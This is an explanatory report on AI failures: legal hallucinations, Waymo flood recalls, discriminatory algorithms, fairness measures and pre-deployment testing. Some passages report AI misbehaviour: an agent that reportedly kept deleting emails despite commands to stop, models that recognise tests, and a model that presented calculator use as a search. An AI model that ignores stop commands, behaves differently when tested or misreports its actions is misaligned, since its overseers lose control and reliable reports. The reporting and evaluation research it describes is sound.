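Errors of this kind keep appearing in court filings. Atherton lists an emergency bankruptcy motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious law firms, reportedly filed with AI-generated errors in April 2026. Four lawyers were reportedly sanctioned over a single case, Withers v. City of Aberdeen, in November 2025. In October 2025, false quotations in another case reportedly came from Westlaw CoCounsel, a product made for legal research.

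Search helps but does not eliminate errors, and the CoCounsel case matters because many people expect search to solve the problem. Naboulsi cites earlier tests in which commercial legal tools that could search case law still had error rates of 17% to 33%. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

### Jokes and old pages as sources

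A search engine's AI summary can also go wrong when the search does find something. The system picks out passages that match the question, and an opening time from 2023 matches just as well as the current one. A language model then rewrites the passages as one smooth answer, which removes most of the signs a reader would use to judge how far to trust each passage, such as the name of a satirical website, the replies under a joke, or the date.

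Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, became notorious in May 2024 for presenting jokes as advice. They recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, which came from an old joke on Reddit, and eating one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

AI Overviews continued to make absurd errors in 2025, some of which didn't come from bad sources. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that the system had explained the meaning of made-up idioms such as "never wash a rabbit in a cabbage". The user supplied the false premise, and the system made up a meaning to fit it. AI Overviews also confused a conjuror's magic wand with a sex toy called the Magic Wand.

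None of this gives a current error rate for AI Overviews. Humanity's First Exam doesn't either, because it tested the models without search. The exam does show that models released in the second half of 2026, including Google's, still sometimes accept a false premise, so errors like those about the rabbit and the cabbage probably still occur.

### Missing practical context

A system can detect the right thing and still respond senselessly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after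 defect*.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that, according to its filing with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), "may slow but not stop" when they meet floodwater. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and most water on the road is a puddle, but human drivers also know that floodwater can be much deeper than it looks and can carry a car away. The space for the cause is blank in the filing. The Next Web reported that the decision software had no rule requiring a full stop for water, which would fit the defect described.

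Waymo temporarily used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. A month later, on 20 May, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road, this time in Atlanta, and the company halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Next Web noted that the flooding in Atlanta had begun before the National Weather Service issued its warning. A fix that depends on forecasts fails when the forecast is late, so the car still needs to be able to respond to water on the road.

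An Atlanta passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that a Waymo got stuck in water three times during one ride. The second time, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, so it may not have detected the water. That may be a different fault from the one in San Antonio.

Another Waymo recall shows how hard it is to separate the two. Some cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the zones or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Better sensors might help with the first problem but would not help with the second.

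### Small mistakes that turn into actions

When a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user can ignore the bad paragraph it writes, but an AI agent bases its next step on the mistake. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear old newsletters out of an inbox, and the agent treats everything from a mailing list as a newsletter. Its next steps follow reasonably from that mistake. It searches for mailing lists, finds the one that a hospital uses for appointments, and deletes those messages too.

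Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the others, it will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. It may complete the task more often than that, because it can fix some mistakes along the way, but it often cannot undo deleting a file or sending an email.

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. Atherton's list also includes an uncrewed US Navy vessel that reportedly capsized a support boat in June 2025 after someone sent it a command by accident. The person's mistake was probably small, but it led to harm because the vessel carried out the command at once.

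### Why averages rise while absurd errors remain

An average counts every question equally. Suppose a test has 900 hard questions and 100 easy ones, and a new model raises the score on the hard ones from 50% to 80% while staying at 97% on the easy ones. Overall accuracy rises from 54.7% to 81.7%, but the model still gets three easy questions wrong. Those three errors will look worse because people now expect more of the model.

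The errors that remain can also persist when a model is asked again. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of getting at least one right answer in Humanity's First Exam rises only from 97.8% with one try to 97.9% with four, because it gets about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time. Asking a different model may not help either. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version.

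Newer models have improved most on text and symbols. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and got the right answer. In 2026, letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Reasoning helps a model catch a slip in its working, but it can't recover an object that the model failed to detect in the picture.

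Progress on invented facts is harder to judge because the rate depends heavily on the questions. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a Stanford report that found hallucination rates between 22% and 94% across 26 leading models. Results from the two OpenAI models above suggest that developers can cut false answers sharply by letting a model decline to answer.

Error rates have changed less on tasks that demand an answer. Programmers who ask a model for code often get the names of software packages to install, and some of those packages do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names they mentioned. An earlier study had measured 3.59% for the best model of 2024. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under it, so that programmers who follow a model's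 advice install that code.

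## How discriminatory errors arise and are measured

A system can learn to treat groups of people differently in the same way it learns to mistake grass for a sheep. The training examples may be flawed, or the developers may have trained the system to predict the wrong thing. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because they see only the results. One American health-care algorithm is an exception, because researchers obtained its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

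### Predicting cost instead of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year in the United States.

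The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Black patients were, on average, sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

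This happened because the programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Cost is a convenient proxy for need because insurers already record it and sick people usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including difficulty getting to a doctor, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

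The software predicted costs accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new versions of the software that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

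The version that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients than the version that predicted costs. Its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost version. A hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients would have a reason to keep the cost version. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and a hospital with that aim has little reason to prefer patients just because they are expensive.

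Doctors made the final decision on many patients but corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level.

### Bad labels, missing people and feedback

Developers can choose the right target and still have bad labels for it. A company that wants to predict which applicants will do good work might use its managers' performance ratings as the labels, but the managers may rate women lower than men for the same work. Testing will not reveal the problem, because the company will compare the system's predictions with more ratings from the same managers.

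Discriminatory errors can also arise when a group makes up a small share of the training data. Suppose a training set contains 9,500 people from a majority and 500 from a minority, and the training procedure finds a pattern that gets 1% more of the majority right and 10% more of the minority wrong. The system keeps the pattern because it removes 95 errors and adds only 50. Collecting more examples from the minority would usually help here, but it would not have helped in the hospital case, where more records of Black patients would only have made the software's estimates of their lower costs more precise.

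A system's decisions can also distort the data that developers use to train its successor. Imagine two groups of 10,000 benefit claimants, each with mistakes in 5% of claims. An agency that trusts the first group less checks 1,000 claims from that group and only 200 from the second, and finds 50 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. If the agency's records treat every unchecked claim as correct, the first group appears to make five times as many mistakes. A system trained on those records will send even more inspectors to the first group, and they will find more mistakes there.

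### Nationality as a risk factor in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a trained model to look for errors and fraud in applications for childcare benefit, which covers part of what working parents pay for childcare. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a family.

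The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority did not need the information, since non-citizens living legally in the country could also claim the benefit. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

A high score led only to a check, but officials stopped payments while they investigated. They often demanded back the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. They refused repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many fell into debt or lost their homes. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state then offered each wronged parent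 at least €30,000.

Courts also placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, although in 2022 Statistics Netherlands found no evidence that the affair had made such placements more likely.

It is unclear how much of the harm came from the model. Many of the families came under suspicion because they used a childcare agency that officials were investigating. Officials also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. The harsh repayment rules applied regardless of how a family had been selected. Without those rules, a discriminatory risk score would still have been wrong but would have caused far less damage.

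### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

The Dutch tax authority needed to remove nationality from its model, but removing such data does not guarantee that a model will be unbiased. The American hospital software was biased even though it never received the patients' race.

One reason discriminatory errors arise is that other information can reveal a characteristic missing from the data. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on hiring software, gives the example of a postcode that affects whether a system rates a candidate as qualified. Several weak clues can also add up to strong evidence. Suppose three facts on a CV, such as a sport, a college and a gap in employment, each indicate the applicant's sex correctly 70% of the time. If the clues are independent and all point to a woman, and half of all applicants are women, the applicant has about a 93% chance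 of being a woman. A system that gives weight to facts found more often on women's CVs can therefore treat women differently without working out an applicant's sex as a separate step.

An employer could delete those facts too, but would lose legitimate information with most of them. A long list of previous jobs may reveal someone's age, but it is also the main evidence of their experience.

Deleting an attribute such as sex also does not fix a bad target or bad labels, and it can create unfairness. Women commit new crimes less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that predicts reoffending without knowing a defendant's sex will tend to overestimate the risk for women.

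An organisation that stops recording a characteristic will find it hard to measure discrimination based on it. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the hospital's bias only because its records included patients' race. A sensible compromise is to withhold such data from the system that makes the decisions but give it to the people who test the system.

### One threshold for unlike groups

Applying the same threshold to everyone can produce more errors for one group than another, because the same score can mean different things for different groups. Face search software scores how alike two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above the threshold. If it gives higher scores to photographs of two different Black women than to photographs of two different white men, it will falsely match Black women more often.

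This happened in the test that revealed the bias in the British police's national face search. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searching about 180,000 custody photographs for 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The right person was in the database in 3,513 of the searches and absent in another 3,914. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

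| Threshold | False matches: white | False matches: Asian | False matches: Black | Correct matches: white | Correct matches: Asian | Correct matches: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

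At a setting of 0.80, the false match rate is more than a hundred times as high for Black subjects as for white subjects. At 0.70 it is about four times as high, but the gap is 39 percentage points, compared with about 5 at 0.80. Someone could therefore make the bias look small by accurately quoting either the ratio at 0.70 or the gap at 0.80. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the search misses 13% of Black subjects and 2% of Asian subjects. Of the four settings, 0.85 comes closest to treating the groups equally while still finding nearly everyone.

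A false match mostly affects the person the search wrongly returns, rather than the person in the picture. Wrong candidates usually belong to the same group as the person sought, so which groups are affected also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at 0.70 as if the searches had matched police arrest figures. Black women made up about 1% of arrests but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, while white men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of those candidates. These figures are only a rough guide to the real system, because the test database held equal numbers of each group.

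The Home Office has refused to say which threshold the police use, but its *Summary* (2025) states that at the police's setting, the search finds the right person over 99% of the time if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the search reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

When police chiefs briefly raised the threshold in 2024, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to documents obtained by Liberty Investigates. Some of the lost matches must have been false leads, but others may have been real suspects, especially since CCTV images are often much worse than the photographs in the test. The figures do not show how many were of each kind.

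Better software can remove much of this dilemma. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the planned replacement on the same photographs. Across a wide range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and made no false matches, so there were no differences between groups. Outside that range, differences reappeared. At one very strict setting, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. The photographs were clear, however, and according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

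### Three measures of fairness

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio, the share selected in the less favoured group divided by the share selected in the more favoured group. A hypothetical hiring tool that invites 18% of women and 30% of men has a ratio of 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the tool selects both groups at the same rate. Calculating the ratio does not require knowing who was suitable for the job.

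A tool has equal error rates across two groups if it wrongly rejects the same share of suitable people in each group and wrongly selects the same share of unsuitable people in each.

Precision is the share of selected people who are suitable, and equal precision requires this share to be the same in both groups. For example, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. That figure combines all groups, so it doesn't show whether precision was equal across them.

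All three sound like things a fair system should achieve. Unfortunately, a system usually cannot achieve them all at once.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In the first group 500 are suitable, and in the second 200 are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are called base rates. A hiring tool selects 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable people in each group, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

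| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people selected | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 |
| Total selected | 500 | 320 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

The selection-rate ratio is 32% divided by 50%, or 0.64. Four in five of the people selected from the first group are suitable, compared with only half of those selected from the second. The tool makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but the second group contains many more unsuitable people for it to wrongly select.

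The general relationship is:

suitable ÷ unsuitable among those selected = (suitable ÷ unsuitable among applicants) × (share of suitable selected ÷ share of unsuitable selected)

For the first group this is 1 × 4 = 4, or four suitable people for every unsuitable one. For the second group it is ¼ × 4 = 1. Equal error rates make the last factor the same for both groups, so if the base rates differ, precision must differ too.

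The employer could try to fix this by using a different threshold for the second group. With a tool about as good at telling suitable people from unsuitable ones, the results might look like this:

| Aim for the second group | Suitable selected | Unsuitable selected | Precision | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% | 0.64 |
| Equal precision | 80 of 200 | 20 of 800 | 80% | 0.20 |
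| Equal selection rates | 185 of 200 | 315 of 800 | 37% | 1.00 |

Equal precision requires a much stricter threshold, which excludes 120 of the 200 suitable people in the second group. If selection rates are made equal instead, the threshold must be looser, and unsuitable people in the second group become about twice as likely to be selected as those in the first.

A perfect tool would select all the suitable people and nobody else. It would have equal error rates and equal precision, but its selection-rate ratio would be 200 divided by 500, or 0.40, which is lower than the imperfect tool's 0.64. The ratio can therefore improve as a tool gets worse, which is a good reason never to use it alone.

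### Which measure should count

A dispute over this conflict began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had labelled about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both sides' figures were correct, but ProPublica was comparing error rates and Northpointe was comparing precision.

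The argument for equal error rates is that people who would have done nothing wrong should face the same risk of a false accusation, whatever their race, and high precision does not ensure this. The argument for equal precision is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise a judge or recruiter would have to take a person's race into account to use the score properly.

Supporters of comparing selection rates distrust the records that the other two measures depend on. The Florida data recorded new arrests, and police do not catch every offender or watch every neighbourhood equally. In the hiring example, the figures of 500 and 200 might come from managers who underrate the second group. If the two groups are equally suitable, the ratio of 0.64 points to an injustice that the other measures would not show. But if the difference is real, forcing the ratio to 1 makes the employer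 reject better applicants from the first group, without changing the schooling or training that produced the difference.

Others say that the choice of measure should depend on the use. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same score, because the hospital used the score to find patients who needed help. Narayanan calculated several measures for each hiring tool instead of choosing one. The National Physical Laboratory accepts differences between groups if they have no practical effect on the people concerned.

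It seems right to choose a fairness measure based on how the system will be used, but only after checking the prediction target and the labels. If the hospital had compared its software's predictions with costs, it would have concluded that the software was fair. Once the target and labels have been checked, the measure should focus on the more harmful error, which is a false positive in a police search but a false negative in a programme that offers extra care.

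### Tests that point in opposite directions

Face recognition sometimes identifies Black people more often than others, even though audits such as Gender Shades made it known for working worst for Black people. In a University of Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past the cameras of a live system that Essex Police use to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Matt Bland, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that a Black offender is therefore more likely to be caught than a white one. One possible cause is that the developers trained the software too heavily on Black faces.

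The National Physical Laboratory tested the same software and found no statistically significant differences by race or sex. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the rate of correct matches in this test was also highest for Black men, at 94%, and lowest for white men, at 86%. Both studies therefore found a difference in the same direction, but they differ on whether it could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy figures are much further apart, at 89% for the laboratory and 50.7% for Cambridge, which shows that a laboratory test can badly overestimate how well a system will work on a street.

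The evidence on false matches is weaker. Essex Police (2026) say that neither study found that the software disproportionately misidentifies anyone. But four of the six people it misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, compared with only a quarter of the participants. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, there would have been about a 4% chance that four or more of the six were Black. That is a reason to run a larger test, because six cases are too few to show whether the software misidentifies Black people disproportionately.

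Essex resumed using the cameras in April 2026, and the company that makes the software announced that the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match (Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*). This is good news for innocent passers-by, but a count of false matches does not measure whether the cameras still miss more white suspects than Black ones.

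Thresholds also do not transfer between products. Essex had said it would treat groups equally by using a threshold of "0.6 or above", but the campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that the figure came from a test of another company's software. The Metropolitan Police used that software, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted that the force's trials from 2016 to 2019 had set the threshold at 0.55, where the software performed worse for Black people.

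Results from tests of language models in hiring conflict even more. In 2024, University of Washington researchers had three models rank CVs. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and they never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the direction has since changed. They tested 14 models on real American adverts for entry-level jobs, using pairs of invented candidates who were identical except for their names. One name in each pair was distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The model considered one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 such pairs, and 13 of the models also judged pairs that differed by sex. The results for four of them show the range:

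| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names or men. Its racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points economists had measured among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. The newer models either had no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training, which aims to make models behave well, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test it and had only one model from 2023.

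Part of the disagreement with the Washington study comes from how each team reported its results. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the 1,396 pairs where its answers differed, it chose the white candidate 953 times, or 68% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as a gap of 2 points or as a 68% preference. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and ranking forces a model to choose between candidates it might otherwise have accepted.

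Gaps this small would pass an ordinary check of selection rates. If a model invited 50% of one group and 47% of the other to interview, the ratio would be 94%, well above the 80% that many audits of hiring tools require. But across a million applications split equally between the groups, the second group would still receive 15,000 fewer invitations.

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' stated opinions rather than their decisions. It asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with pairs of opposite statements, such as that men make better managers and that women do. All ten favoured female managers over male ones and older workers over younger ones. The result for women fits the newer models' preference for women in the paired CVs. But a model could easily agree with a statement favouring older workers and still not invite one to an interview.

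Tests that present one CV at a time also cannot detect effects that depend on who else applies. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two nurses, one with more experience of patient care and the other with more experience of clinical decisions. Adding a third candidate who was slightly worse than the first in both respects, and so should have been irrelevant, made the models more likely to choose the first. For GPT-3.5, the size of this effect also depended on the third candidate's sex. Newer models may not behave this way.

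These results don't measure the bias of any particular hiring product. Gao and colleagues used one set of instructions and turned off the reasoning of some models. They also changed only the names, while a real CV may reveal sex or race through colleges, clubs and gaps in employment. However, their results show that bias can change direction between versions from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear preference. A hiring tool that runs on such a model could therefore start favouring a different group after a routine software update.

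## How much can be known before deployment

Designers may be able to foresee what kind of failure a system will have, how often it will happen, or which exact case will go wrong. They can often foresee the kind of failure even when they cannot foresee the exact case.

### Kind, rate and instance

A law firm about to adopt an AI tool that drafts court filings can expect the tool to invent a case sooner or later, because similar tools have done so many times. It can estimate the rate by having the tool draft 500 typical filings and looking up every citation. But the firm cannot know whether a particular motion next March will cite a ruling that doesn't exist. That depends on a dispute that has not started yet, on how a lawyer words the request, and on chance, since a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next.

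The firm can prevent the harm without knowing in advance which motion will contain a false citation, as long as somebody looks up every citation before filing. It can use the rate of false citations to work out whether the tool still saves time after that checking.

How much a team can foresee also depends on how narrowly it describes the kind of failure. The prediction that a tool will make mistakes is certain to be true but too vague to be useful. Anybody listing the hazards for a self-driving car would include flooded roads, but fewer people would add that the car might detect the water, slow down and keep going, as the Waymo in San Antonio did.

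An employer can foresee that a hiring tool may treat men and women differently, but may not know which it will favour. Even after the tool has been used, the individuals it discriminated against may remain unknown. If it invites 30% of men and 18% of equally qualified women to interview, nobody can say which of the rejected women a fair tool would have invited.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers run a system 3,000 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. At any higher rate the chance would be even smaller. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, after *N* clean tests:

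95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*N*

This is less reassuring than it sounds for a system with a million uses a day:

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. At one minute per result, one person working full time would need about 25 years to judge three million results.

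The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Thirty questions asked a hundred times each make 3,000 tests, but they provide much less evidence than 3,000 different questions, because a model may get the same question right every time or wrong every time. The bound is looser for small groups of users. If 5% of the 3,000 tests involve people over 80, that is only 150 tests, and the bound on the failure rate for this group is 2%.

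The most important assumption is that the tests are representative of real use. Suppose all 3,000 tests are in English, but 2% of users write in Spanish, and the system fails one time in ten in Spanish. It will then fail 2,000 times a day, twice the supposed maximum. Another 100,000 tests in English would make the calculated bound much lower without revealing any of those failures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

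Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information out of a clean test. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A thousand queries then yield a thousand probabilities instead of a thousand passes. The method has five steps:

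1. Define the behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. Collect perhaps 1,000 queries from the same source as those expected in use.
3. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, either by generating many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
4. Fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities.
5. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

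If *p*(*n*) is the highest probability to expect among *n* queries, the curve is:

−log *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The ten highest probabilities determine *C* and *k*. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 does so with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻³. Increasing the number of queries tenfold has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The next tenfold increase shrinks it by a quarter again, to 2.25, a probability of about 1 in 180, and the one after that shrinks it to 1.69. So the developers should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about one time in 50, although the worst query in their own test did so only one time in 1,000.

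Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared these with the results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. Underestimates, which give developers false confidence, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

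A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a curve based on ten numbers can change a lot if one of them changes. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models receive billions. They relied on the assumption that queries after release would resemble those in the test, but real attackers adapt. Because the method starts from a defined behaviour, it can only forecast the rate of failures that somebody has already thought of.

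Researchers have since found ways to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the change. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no harmful answers could show only that the probability was below about 1 in 170. But a developer cannot assume that a rate measured for one customer will hold for another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the results varied substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts.

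### When tests differ from use

A test can mislead even if it uses the right task and the right kind of people. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for signs of race or sex, such as names. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the test, four freely available models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

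Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

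The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases do not seem to explain the gaps. Reading the models' explanations did not help explain them either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and it never mentioned either as a reason.

These models are now out of date, and even the realistic version left out detailed job descriptions. The result still limits what later tests can prove. Gao and colleagues found no clear gap in GPT-5.4-mini in 2026, but they used only one set of instructions, so their finding may not hold for an employer who adds a page about company culture.

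Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use, however carefully the testers choose their questions.

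Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to solve both problems by replaying real conversations. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each, had a newer model write a replacement, and counted the misbehaviour in the new answers. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about the tools the model had used.

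The replays predicted changes in behaviour much better than prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, counting only the kinds of misbehaviour where a comparison was possible. The chosen prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often ordinary users will run into them.

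Predicting exact rates was harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but one was wrong by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were also no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, mainly because many did.

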